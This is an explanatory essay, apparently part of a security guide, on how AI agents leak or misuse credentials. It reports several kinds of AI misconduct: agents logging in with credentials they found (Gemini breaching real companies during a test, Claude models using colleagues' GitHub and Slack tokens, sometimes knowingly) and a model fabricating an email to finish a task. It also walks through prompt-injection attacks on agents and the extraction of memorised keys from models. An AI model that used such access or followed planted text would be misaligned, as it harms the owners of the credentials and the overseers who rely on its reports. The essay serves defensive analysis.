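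The remaining route is to plant text that makes the model use its access on the attacker's behalf, as the user in Hardy's story did with the compiler, while the secret stays where it is. Suppose a credential broker holds the access token, and the assistant has a tool for cancelling orders. If text in a ticket gets the assistant to request the cancellation of someone else's order, the broker attaches the token as it does to every request, and the order system cancels the order. This happens without the model seeing the token or any confidential information leaving the company.

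In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison names three conditions that together allow prompt injection to steal data: access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out. He calls this combination the lethal trifecta. An attacker who wants to misuse the assistant's access, for example to cancel orders, doesn't need a way to send information out. The assistant only has to read the planted text and have the authority to cancel orders. Closing every outgoing channel therefore prevents theft but not this kind of damage.

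An agent can also have authority because people rely on its judgement. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that review pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. One pull request added a security module with a subtle flaw, along with an instruction file that told the reviewer not to comment on that kind of code. Claude followed the file and reported only unrelated matters. It found the flaw when the researchers left the file out. The attack used no credential and disclosed no information, but maintainers who trusted the review would have accepted a weakness into their software.

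Kenney and colleagues likewise argue that hiding a credential from the model prevents most of the copies made during propagation but doesn't make execution safe. Vulnerability details differ because they give the assistant no authority. An attacker who wants the report on the login page has to extract the text, either by asking for it or by planting a request.

### Can a model keep a secret it was told to keep?

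*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando et al., 2024) describes one large early test of direct requests, a contest at the 2024 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML). The organisers put a short secret in the standing instructions of two models, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 70B. Teams first wrote defences, which could combine further instructions, a Python program that edited the model's output, and a second model call to check or rewrite it. The organisers rejected any defence that made the model useless for other questions, and accepted 44 of the 72 submissions. Teams then tried to extract the secrets from one another's systems.

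Attackers held 137,063 chats, and 5,461 of them (4%) produced the secret. Every one of the 44 defences failed at least once. The three winning defences all planted decoy secrets and used a program to delete the real one from the output. Such a program can delete the secret only in the forms its author thought of, and a model can express it in many others. Attackers also did better when they persisted. Fifteen per cent of the successful chats had four or more messages from the attacker, compared with about 6% of the unsuccessful ones.

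Both models are long out of date, so the 4% shows little about current ones. Developers have also had time to add better defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 such defences, some against prompt injection and others against users who try to get forbidden answers. The designers of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero. The paper argues that the rates were this low because the designers had tested with fixed lists of old attacks, or with automated attacks that nobody had adapted to the defence.

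"The Attacker Moves Second" tested 12 defences using a program that repeatedly proposed a text, measured how close it came to succeeding, and revised it. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. One defence, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model focused on it. Another, Spotlighting, uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text. The fixed attacks of a standard benchmark succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against these two defences, while the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. In a contest with over 500 participants, people found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

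These percentages aren't comparable with the SaTML contest's 4%, which is the share of single chats that worked. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, so they gave the attacker plenty of computing power and chose whichever method seemed most likely to break it. Their percentages reflect what a long search can achieve.

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report attack success rates per attempt for more recent models. They ran a public contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models with planted text. Each of the 41 scenarios gave an agent an ordinary job, such as sorting email or fixing a bug, and let the attacker control one piece of the material it read. To succeed, the attacker had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, keep any sign of it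 out of the agent's final answer. The contest therefore tested whether agents follow planted text more than whether they keep secrets, but planted text that can trigger one harmful tool call can often trigger another that discloses a credential.

The participants made about 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 succeeded. Every model failed at least some of the time. Attempts succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (1.3%), and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). They succeeded more often against agents that called tools (4.8%) than against those working on code (2.5%).

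Contest participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages an outsider usually wouldn't have. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But participants couldn't respond to the agent's actions and try again within the same conversation, and SaTML suggests that longer conversations favour attackers. Several of the companies whose models were tested helped design the scenarios and sponsored the contest, but participants saw the models only under random names, which makes favouritism by the attackers unlikely.

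### Why a low rate fails against repeated attempts

A rate of 0.5% looks reassuring for one malicious ticket, but a web form accepts as many tickets as someone cares to send. The earlier calculation for 200 sessions also works for repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, an attacker who wants a chance *q* of at least one success needs *n* attempts:

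*n* = ln(1 − *q*) / ln(1 − *p*)

| Success rate per attempt | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 8 | 34 |
| 4% | 17 | 74 |
| 0.5% | 139 | 598 |
| 0.05% | 1,386 | 5,990 |

If a model is ten times harder to fool, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. That is a real obstacle when a person writes each attempt by hand and somebody notices the first hundred, but a small one when a program can submit tickets all night.

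Real attempts aren't independent, and the contests show how far off the formula can be. At SaTML, the 137,063 chats came from 1,186 pairings of an attacking team with a defence, or about 116 chats per pairing. If each chat had an independent 4% chance of success and the chats were spread evenly, the secret would have leaked in about 99% of the pairings. It leaked in 610, or 51%. In the other contest, participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 over 37 scenarios. The formula predicts success in about 30 scenarios, but participants succeeded in only 13. They spread their attempts unevenly, which explains part of the gap. The rest suggests that some set-ups are much harder to break than the average rate implies, and others much easier.

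A company whose system is one of those that are hard to attack is better off than the table suggests, but it can't easily find that out. Persistence also kept working in the contest, where the number of successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts.

The formula also understates the defender's risk, because an attacker who finds a text that works can use it again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the model they had come from, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. The attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other models. One family of nearly identical texts worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The 0.5% rate therefore applies while an attacker is still searching for a text that works. Once someone has found one, the next company to receive it faces a much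 higher rate.

### Credential theft from coding agents on GitHub

Contests use invented secrets, but credentials for real products have been exposed on GitHub, where developers store and share code. GitHub's Actions service runs automated jobs, called workflows, when something happens in a project. Many projects have put an agent into a workflow to review pull requests or to answer issues, which are posts that report a bug or ask for a change. Anyone can open an issue on a public project. The agent needs a credential to reach its model and usually an access token for the project.

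In April 2026, Guan disclosed in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* that outsiders could get three widely used agents, Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent, to publish these credentials. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University assisted him, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. All three agents were vulnerable because they read text from strangers while running on machines that held the project's credentials, and they had tools that could find the credentials and post them where the strangers could read them. In most cases, opening the issue or pull request started the workflow, so the stranger didn't have to wait for a user.

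GitHub had protected its agent with three further layers, and Guan got past all of them. The first removed credentials from the process in which the agent ran commands, but other processes on the same machine kept theirs. The second scanned outgoing changes for credentials, but only in their usual format, the same weakness that makes scanners miss passwords in saved commands. The third was a firewall that limited which sites the agent could contact. It had to allow GitHub because the agent's job was to post there, and the attacker would look for the credentials in those posts.

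The companies disagreed somewhat about whose problem this is. Anthropic rated the flaw's severity 9.4 out of 10 and blocked one command, but replied that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Google paid Guan a $1,337 reward. GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that posed no significant risk, then reopened it, called it an architectural limitation and paid $500. Guan concedes that GitHub by default withholds a project's secrets from workflows triggered by outsiders' pull requests, so a project is exposed only if its maintainers have changed this default or if the agent responds to some other event, such as a new issue.

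Three agents are too few to show how common the problem is. *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study by Guan and four researchers at Johns Hopkins, describes a program the team built to look for it. The program traces whether a stranger's text can reach an agent in a given workflow, records how the workflow inserts that text into the prompt and which tools the agent has, and then searches for a text that achieves a harmful result. The team ran it on private copies of projects, with made-up secrets. Of 112,568 workflows in active projects, they counted 4,174 that an outsider could hijack. In every GitHub example they list, the attack stole credentials.

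That is 3.7% of the workflows, but the team collected workflows from any active project that had one. Many presumably contain no agent, so the share among workflows with an agent must be higher. The affected workflows rely on just 15 reusable components, including the official ones for Claude Code and Gemini CLI, so a few repairs could protect many projects. Several companies had made repairs after the team reported its findings.

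Fendley and colleagues' program defeated every safeguard in nine combinations of component and model, after an average of 2.3 to 6 rounds of trial and revision. The attack on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which resisted 99% of attempts in Dziemian and colleagues' contest, took five rounds. The two results don't contradict each other, because the component in that test had no safeguards of its own and each round involved a good deal of analysis. They suggest that the number of attempts matters less when the attacker knows the system well.

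A public workflow gives the attacker that knowledge, because anyone can read its instructions and list of tools. An attacker can also copy the project, as the researchers did, and practise on the copy, where nobody is watching. The company's logs might then show only the malicious issue that worked. Blocking a user after ten suspicious tickets is worthwhile, but it doesn't stop an attacker who has practised elsewhere.

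Removing an agent's tools may not be enough to stop an attack. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026), a study of 1,033 AI-assisted components, distinguishes planted text that influences an agent directly from planted text that shapes the model's output, which a script later uses. In the second pattern, a model that can only write text may still cause harm if an ordinary program acts on what it writes.

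### GitLost

GitHub introduced Agentic Workflows in February 2026. SC World's *'GitLost' prompt injection leaks private repos via GitHub Agentic Workflows* explains that developers describe a job in plain language, and an agent with permission to read repositories and call tools carries it out. In July, the security company Noma disclosed that such an agent could publish private code, and named the flaw GitLost.

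An attacker opened an issue in an organisation's public repository and included instructions for GitHub's AI agent. According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the workflow started when someone assigned an issue. The agent then read one of the organisation's private repositories and copied its contents into a public comment. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that a single issue was enough.

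The attacker never obtained a credential. *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos* points out that campaigns of this kind need neither stolen credentials nor programming skill. The agent had permission to read the private repository and to comment in public, and it used both. Replacing the organisation's credentials afterwards would have helped only if the private code had passwords written in it. If the repository contained reports of unfixed flaws, those would have become public too, and the organisation could not have revoked them.

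The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* relays Noma's view that no code change can fix the flaw. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) describes the workflow as misconfigured, which implies that its owner could have prevented the leak. Both can be right. Nobody can guarantee that the agent will ignore a stranger's instructions, but an agent that answers public issues rarely needs to read private repositories. Without that access, the same issue would have produced at worst an odd comment. An inventory of stored secrets would not show this kind of excess access.

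Before Noma's finding, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner had shown in 2025 that an issue in a public repository could make an agent reveal its user's private ones, the case Willison describes. That agent connected to GitHub differently, through GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to give models tools. The weakness lay in the combination of permissions, and it returned when GitHub offered the same combination in a new product.

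### Do newer models solve the problem?

Much of this evidence concerns models that their makers have since replaced, and newer ones do resist planted text better. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed their stored attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Isbarov and colleagues ran real GitHub workflows with nine models and found that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted every attack tried on them, while every attack on GPT-4o mini succeeded. A company that chose one of the stronger models might reasonably conclude that the results of the 2024 and 2025 contests no longer apply to it.

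Isbarov and colleagues ran each attack in the workflow tests only five times, so the results call for some caution. Five failures in a row are consistent with a very robust model, but also with an attack that works up to 43.4% of the time, at the usual 95% confidence level. Pooling the six attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 into 30 runs would lower that limit to about 11%, though pooling is generous because it treats different attacks as one. An attack with a 0.5% success rate would usually produce no successes in 30 runs, so the test can't distinguish a model that resists every attack from one that is breached as often as Claude Opus 4.5 was in the contest. The test also used a fixed set of named attacks, and the main lesson from Nasr and colleagues is that a defence can withstand such a set and still fail against an attacker who adapts.

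Resistance also depends on how the text arrives. Isbarov and colleagues put some instructions in the description of a pull request and others in a configuration file that was part of the proposed change. The software around the model loads such files as guidance from the project's owner. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted all four description attacks but neither of the two configuration-file attacks. GPT-5 faced only two description attacks and resisted both, but it also failed to resist either configuration-file attack. A model can learn to distrust a stranger's message, but it has little basis for distrusting a stranger's file when the software presents it as the owner's.

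The attack's success also depended on the platform. An attempt to extract an access token through a pull request's description failed in all five runs on GitHub and all five on GitLab, but succeeded in all five on Hugging Face. Isbarov and colleagues suspect that Hugging Face's agent doesn't separate users' text from the owner's instructions in the same way, but they didn't confirm it. A low success rate on one platform may therefore not hold on another, even with the same agent.

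Simulated tests can miss such differences. When the researchers compared three well-known simulators with their live workflows, the best of them, AgentDojo, classed 10 of 14 working attacks as failures, and the other two missed all 14. The simulated machines had no credentials to find, so an agent that obeyed the planted text returned nothing. The simulators weren't designed for this purpose, but a success rate from a simulation that leaves out the credentials may be a poor guide to how a deployed agent would behave.

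Newer models have probably greatly reduced the chance *p* that a given attempt succeeds, but how much the remaining chance matters depends on what the system holds. An attempt is worthwhile if *pV* is greater than *c*, where *V* is the value of the secret to the attacker and *c* is the cost of one attempt. If an access token is worth $10,000 to a thief and *p* is 0.5%, it is worth spending up to $50 on an attempt. If a better model cuts *p* to 0.05%, it is still worth spending up to $5, and submitting a support ticket costs almost nothing. These figures are invented, and someone who only wants to cause damage may not weigh value against cost, but they show why a success rate that is acceptable when the system holds a summary of complaints may be too high when it holds an administrator's password.

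The company has limited influence over *p*, which depends largely on the model's maker and on attackers' ingenuity, but the company decides *V*. An access token that can only read order statuses is worth far less to a thief than one that can read and change the whole database, whichever model holds it.

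## When the agent itself uses a credential it came across

A stray credential can do harm without an attacker. Suppose the ticket assistant now looks up orders with its own access token, which can only read order statuses. The token expires and the lookup fails. While investigating the error, the assistant finds an engineer's administrator password in an old configuration file in its folder, logs in with it and returns the right order status. That login gave the assistant full control of the customer database, even though nobody had planted any text to cause it.

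The database's log shows an ordinary login by the engineer. If the assistant also deleted something, an investigator would question the engineer first.

The same log entry can have different causes. The assistant may have made a mistake, such as taking the file for its own configuration because nothing in it indicated otherwise. It may have read the task too broadly, treating a request to find an order as permission to use any login that works, even though the file names the engineer. Or it may have used the password knowingly, despite an instruction to use only its own access token. "Knowingly" here means that the model has information showing that the access is off-limits, and its reasoning or internal activity reflects this. This definition leaves open whether a model can intend anything in the human sense.

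The remedy depends on why the agent used the credential. Labelling each credential, or keeping each program's credentials in a separate folder, would prevent many mistakes. If the agent interpreted its permission too broadly, a clear statement of what it may use should correct that. Labels and instructions do not stop an agent that knowingly uses a credential without permission, so the company has to remove the credential or enforce a limit outside the model.

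### Unprompted searches

Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke them* describes a test of how readily an agent looks for credentials, run by GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets. The researchers built an imitation GitHub repository and planted nine credentials in its configuration files, change history and side branches (parallel versions of the code). They then ran an agent using ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system with its owner's permission. (Attackers have since started using ARTEX too, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026).) Some prompts told the agent to look for exposed secrets, while others only asked it to assess the repository's security.

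The agent found eight of the nine credentials in every run in which it investigated. It started searching within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt never mentioned credentials. One of the nine was a key for Amazon's cloud service that had been added to the files in one change and deleted in the next, and the agent recovered it from the history.

The model declined to use the credentials, so the test shows only that an agent can find them. It is also weak evidence about agents with ordinary jobs, because the model was asked to assess a repository's security. Searching for secrets is an obvious part of that task, and a human reviewer might well start the same way. GitGuardian also benefits if customers worry about such searches.

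GitGuardian had chosen a version of ARTEX without a secrets scanner, and the agent managed with Git and a standard text-search command, which almost any coding agent has. A company therefore can't prevent such searches by withholding a special tool. Its inventory of what the agent holds also has to include deleted passwords if the agent can read the project's history.

### Gemini and the published credentials

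Google's Gemini used credentials it found during a test in May 2026. Irregular, an Israeli company that tests AI models for their developers, had asked Gemini to retrieve information from a fictional company. A real company happened to have the same name, and Irregular had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet.

According to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, Gemini got into the real company's service in one case by guessing a password. In the other two cases, it searched the web for the company's name, came across public repositories containing other companies' credentials, and used those credentials to enter those companies' systems.

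Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Gemini stopped each time after realising the services were real, and that Google therefore did not consider the incidents misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions. On Google's account, Gemini mistook real services for simulated ones. This is plausible, since its task was to get information out of a company in a simulation, and a simulation could easily include other companies' systems. But the task named one company and the credentials belonged to others, so using them would have been a rather broad reading of the task even inside a simulation. Only the model's reasoning just before it logged in could show whether Google's explanation is the better one.

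Google also compared the episode to a bug bounty exercise, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. An organisation that offers a bug bounty invites researchers to find and report weaknesses in its systems, and sets rules for them. These companies had invited nobody, so the comparison is generous to Google. Irregular didn't inform Google until late July, about two months after the intrusions. Stopping early probably limited the harm, but the model had already gained access.

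Nobody can say for certain why Gemini used credentials and the agent in GitGuardian's test declined, because the two ran under different conditions. Their tasks may be part of the reason. In a security assessment, finding a credential is a useful result, and logging in with it adds little. Gemini had to retrieve information, and logging in could help it do that. If this is right, a company should worry most about agents that a stray credential would help to finish their tasks.

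OpenAI's agents used both credentials they were given and credentials they found in ways that OpenAI had not intended. In its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI explains that it had given agents in its research environment a shared credential for obtaining software packages. The agents also used it to leave messages for one another, and OpenAI later removed it from new workloads. Installing a package mostly requires read permission, so the write permission that allowed the messages was probably unnecessary. Agents also found credentials that users of Hugging Face and other services had exposed publicly, and reused some of them.

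### What developers report about their own models

Gemini and OpenAI's agents were taking cybersecurity tests, which reward breaking in. Developers have also seen agents look for credentials during office work. They publish some of these cases in *system cards*, which describe how they tested a model and what risks they found.

For the Claude Opus 4.6 system card (February 2026), Anthropic gave models tasks in simulated desktop software that it had changed to make the intended solution impossible. It left an obviously unwanted workaround available, such as credentials that would get the model past a login page. Opus 4.6 was slightly less likely than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, to use these workarounds, but it more often used others without asking the user. For example, when it had to forward an email that didn't exist, it sometimes wrote the email itself.

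Opus 4.6 did this even when its standing instructions discouraged it, which earlier models had not. Instructions worked better in Anthropic's separate test of impossible coding tasks, where asking the model to report an unreasonable task instead of cheating lowered the cheating rate from 50% to 23%. An instruction not to use other people's credentials is therefore worth writing, but a company shouldn't rely on it alone.

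Papirus's video commentary on the same system card, *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor*, describes two cases from Anthropic's internal testing. In one, someone asked the model to open a pull request on GitHub, but the model wasn't logged in. It searched the system, found another person's access token and used it without asking. In the other, it had no tool for reaching an internal knowledge base, so it used a Slack access token it found on the machine. This account is second-hand, but it closely resembles what Anthropic later reported about another model. If the model could tell whose GitHub token it was, the first case was more than a mistake, because being asked to open a pull request didn't give it permission to act as a colleague.

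In the later report, the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic states that the model sometimes searched for Slack or GitHub credentials when it had none. Anthropic found this by using software to review records of the model's internal use. The behaviour was more common in earlier versions than in the final one. The software detected attempts to get around restrictions of any kind in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses by the model). Many of these attempts failed, and only some were searches for credentials.

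The average is low partly because most completions give the model no reason to get around anything. Attempts were most common when the model lacked access that it needed or when a fault stopped its work. The more useful figure for a company is how often a blocked agent tries something it shouldn't. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the model is blocked in one completion in 1,000, that every attempt happens then, and that the overall rate is exactly 0.01%:

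*P*(attempt, given blocked) = *P*(attempt) / *P*(blocked) = 0.0001 / 0.001 = 0.1

A blocked model would then make an attempt 10% of the time. If blocks occurred in one completion in 100, it would do so 1% of the time. A company whose agents often run into expired logins could therefore see a much higher rate of attempts than Anthropic's average.

This makes least privilege harder to apply. An agent with less access runs into more refusals, and it is most likely to look for another way after a refusal, much as NordLayer's assistant did when its usual file was missing. If a company narrows the agent's access but leaves an administrator's password in a nearby file, the agent could therefore use that password more often. The company should remove stray credentials before it narrows the agent's access, and give the agent an easy way to ask a person for more.

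Some of this behaviour appears to be knowing. Anthropic's researchers examined Mythos Preview's internal activity during several kinds of unwanted action. They regularly found representations of rule violation, security risk and concealment, even when the model's written reasoning gave no clear sign of them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 similarly reports that the model still sometimes takes reckless actions to achieve a user's goal and is aware that they are transgressive. Neither finding is specific to credentials, and interpreting a model's internal activity is uncertain, but the findings suggest that better labels won't prevent every case.

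A model may also refuse an obvious theft and still misuse a credential during ordinary work. Anthropic tested an early version of Mythos Preview for 24 hours before wider internal use, and the model refused to help steal important cryptographic keys even under pressure. The most concerning behaviour appeared only when Anthropic later monitored the model in daily use. Anthropic thinks it had not tested long tasks enough. Misuse is harder to recognise during a long job than in a direct request to steal a key, because a login that fails three hours in looks like one more technical problem to solve.

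### The exposed credential or the agent's training

A columnist in SC Media argues that the Gemini case "was never really an AI story". In two of the three intrusions, the model did what anyone with the credential could have done, and the credential worked because its owner had published it and never revoked it. The columnist adds that Irregular's test had similar results with models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, so the problem can't be specific to Google.

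In this view's favor, revoking an exposed credential stops every person, script or model that finds it. But the models could still be at fault even though several companies' models gave similar results, because the companies may all train them in similar ways. Finding a working password also doesn't give a model permission to use it. If a contractor found another company's password in a public file and logged in, few people would accept the owner's carelessness as an excuse. Revoking exposed credentials also wouldn't have prevented Gemini's third intrusion, which didn't need one.

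Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said that the breaches "highlight the importance of training powerful AI models to act responsibly". OpenAI's investigation partly supports this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that agents in one training run increasingly probed their environment when the proper tools were missing or broken, and that some received rewards after using methods OpenAI had not intended. Rewards make the behaviour that preceded them more likely. If a training task checks only whether the agent finished, an agent that finishes by using someone else's login scores higher than one that stops to ask.

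Developers can't simply punish every shortcut in training because, as OpenAI points out, people often want an agent to find hidden efficiencies. This makes it hard to draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable shortcuts. Anthropic changed how it trained Mythos Preview after seeing the unwanted behaviour and believes the final version is greatly improved, but the behaviour has not disappeared. Training therefore seems able to make these cases rarer, but no developer has shown that it can eliminate them.

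Such an intrusion needs a working credential and an agent that will use it, and each view is right about one of these. Removing either would prevent the intrusion, but few defenders control both. A company whose credential is in a public repository can't control how strangers train or run their agents. For that company, the practical advice is the SC Media columnist's, which is to find out which exposed credentials still work and how much access they give. If the company waited for better-behaved models instead, it would still be exposed to agents running on other models.

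The company that runs the agent can clear credentials from its own machines, but it can't clean up every public repository, so it also has to limit which outside systems the agent can reach. It can't retrain a model that it buys from someone else, but it can compare how different models behave when a login fails and prefer one that stops and asks. It can also give each agent its own account and treat any use of another person's credential as a security incident, even if the agent finished its task and caused no damage. Otherwise staff may see only that the agent finished the task, and the credential will still be there the next time a login fails.

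## Secrets learned in training

A language model that learned a password in training may later write it out, even when the password is nowhere in its context. Deleting the password from every file an agent can read doesn't remove it from the model. Developers train language models on huge collections of text, usually including public code, and some of that code contains working credentials. *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found exposed credentials in more than 100,000 GitHub repositories, with thousands of new credentials appearing every day.

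### How a credential gets into the weights

Suppose a training file contains an access token for a mapping service. During training, the model predicts each unit of text from the text before it, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the correct unit more probable. If *c* is the code before the access token and *s*₁, …, *sₘ* are the units of text that make it up, training lowers the value of

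*L*(*θ*) = −Σᵢ log *p*(*sᵢ* | *c*, *s*₁, …, *sᵢ*₋₁; *θ*)

where *θ* stands for the weights and *p* for the probability that the model assigns. The formula has no term for privacy. Predicting a password correctly lowers *L* in the same way as predicting an ordinary word.

A stolen key works only if every character is right, so the risk of a leak depends heavily on how well the model has learned the key. If a key is 20 tokens long and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.5, it will write the whole key about once in a million attempts (0.5²⁰). If it has learned the key well enough to give each correct token a probability of 0.99, it will do so in about 82% of attempts (0.99²⁰).

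A model is more likely to reproduce a key that is repeated in its training data, because each copy adjusts the weights a little further towards producing it. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied CodeParrot, an open model that writes Python, in *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models*. They found that passages that occurred more often in the training data also occurred more often in the model's output.

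Distinctive text around a key can also lead a model to it. Zhao and colleagues give the examples of a provider's name, the web address of its service and the name of an environment variable. Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2024), in *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, found that models memorised structured data, such as lists that pair names with values, more often than ordinary code. Many credentials are stored in configuration files, which look much like such lists. Both this study and the CodeParrot study found that larger models memorise more.

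Catal, Rani and Gall's *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) found that models were most likely to memorise simple and repetitive snippets, so a random key that appears once is probably much less likely to be memorised than a licence notice that appears in thousands of files.

The CodeParrot study defines a string as *memorised* if it is in the training data and some prompt makes the model produce it. *Extraction* means getting the model to produce the string. Al-Kaswan and colleagues use a narrower definition, calling a string *k-extractable* if it is in the training data and the model produces it when given the *k* units of text that came before it. Anyone with the training data can check whether a string meets the narrower definition. It is almost impossible to show that a string in the training data fails the broader one, because another prompt might work even after a thousand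 have failed.

### Early studies of code models, 2023–2024

By 2021, researchers had extracted verbatim training text from GPT-2, a general language model. Others then looked for the same problem in programming models. Yang and colleagues generated 20,000 outputs from CodeParrot without giving it any code to continue, and found more than 40,000 distinct passages copied from the training data. Most of the passages they examined contained documentation or licence text, but one output included a public network address with a username and password.

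Al-Kaswan and colleagues extracted 47% of their test passages from CodeGen-Mono-16B. They had chosen passages that had at least five copies on GitHub and that a smaller related model could already reproduce, so the share for all of the larger model's training data would be far lower.

*Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* (2023) tested whether code-completion tools, which suggest code as a programmer types, would produce credentials when given public files from which the researchers had removed one. GitHub Copilot produced 2,702 credentials and Amazon CodeWhisperer 129, according to Nie, Xu and colleagues (2024) in *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization*. The 2023 study found two that still worked. Many of the others may have been made up in the right format. Security Boulevard's *Yes, GitHub's Copilot can Leak (Real) Secrets* (2023) explains that some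 of the real ones matched the removed credential while others came from different repositories, so completing one person's file could expose another person's secret.

Nie and colleagues took 1,200 public files containing six types of credential, cut each file off just after the credential's fixed opening characters, and had five open models continue it. They counted a result as real if the service accepted it or if a GitHub search found it outside a usage example. The models produced 1,076 real secrets in 6,000 attempts, or about 18%. That total may count the same secret more than once if several models produced it, but it leaves out credentials that had expired and disappeared from GitHub. The most common type was a test key for the payment company Stripe, which is less dangerous than a live key.

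Nie and colleagues also found a way to tell memorised keys from invented ones. A model typically assigns low probabilities to the first few units of a memorised key, then probabilities close to 1 to the rest. By the tenth unit, the probabilities for all 100 real Google keys exceeded 0.9, while those for invented keys varied widely. This test requires access to the model's probabilities, which commercial services often hide.

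Both studies started from the files that had held the secrets. Anyone who can read a current file can copy the credential from it without using the model. The model adds risk when the owner has since deleted the credential and assumes it is gone.

### Extraction from commercial models in 2026

Zhao and colleagues searched for keys without access to the model's probabilities or the original files. They prompted the model with the standard code for calling a service, which providers usually publish, and kept the answers that had the right format for a key. They then trained a smaller model on these answers on their own computer. This model generated many more candidates, and a program discarded those that looked invented, such as those that repeated the same characters. Because most of the search happens on the attacker's computer, limiting requests to the commercial service protects less than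 it would against repeated direct questions.

For a controlled test, researchers collected 500 valid keys of their own, 100 from each of five providers, and paired them with code in four programming languages. They trained three finished open models a little further on this material, a step called fine-tuning, and then tried to recover the keys from the models' text output alone. The keys had never been public, so the models could not have seen them in earlier training. With the full list of keys, the researchers could tell with certainty whether a key in the output was real or invented.

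| Model | Keys recovered per 100 by direct questions | Keys recovered per 100 by the new method | Lowest and highest provider with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 28.0 | 35.0 | Stripe 5, Google 62 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 30.0 | 35.0 | OpenAI 13, Google 56 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 44.2 | 49.4 | OpenAI 17, Google 65 |

The new method helped, but direct questions alone recovered at least 80% as many keys from each model. An attacker also gets many false keys. With only slight changes to the code that had surrounded the keys in training, about 24% of the plausible Google keys were real, compared with about 2.4% of the plausible OpenAI keys. An attacker would have to try roughly 42 of the OpenAI candidates to find one real key, which gives OpenAI a chance to notice repeated login attempts with keys it never issued.

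These recovery rates are weak evidence of how often keys could be recovered from a large commercial model. Each fine-tuning set had only 100 samples, all containing a key, whereas a key in ordinary training data is a few characters among trillions.

Zhao and colleagues therefore also tested three deployed models. They show two DeepSeek keys and a Google key produced by Qwen3-27B, one DeepSeek key produced by GPT-Codex 5.3, and two DeepSeek keys produced by Claude Haiku 4.5. A GitHub search found a public match for each key. The matches can't be coincidental, since a Google key has 33 variable characters with 64 possible values each, or about 4 × 10⁵⁹ combinations.

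However, a public match doesn't prove that a key works. The researchers never tried the keys, for ethical reasons, so nobody knows how many were still valid. Some could have been revoked, or could be examples that people copy from documentation, which Nie and colleagues found that models also memorise. The researchers describe the six keys as representative but don't give a total or the number of attempts, so the keys show that extraction is possible but not how often it succeeds.

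This makes it hard to say whether models leak more than they did in 2024. The clearer change is that an attacker needs less information. In 2024, Nie and colleagues used the models' probabilities and files that had contained secrets, while the 2026 study used standard code and text returned by a commercial service. *Retracing the Past* (2025) reports a similar advance for ordinary text. Its method, which doesn't require knowledge of the training data, extracted verbatim training text from the older open model Llama 2 70B at rates of up to 22.2%, compared with 2.8% for an earlier method.

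### Cleaning the training data

A developer can scan the training data for credentials and replace each one with a placeholder, which keeps the surrounding code useful. Scanning takes little compute compared with training a large model. Its main drawback is false alarms, since a long random string may be a harmless identifier that the code needs. Nie and colleagues recommend using search patterns together with dedicated scanners such as TruffleHog.

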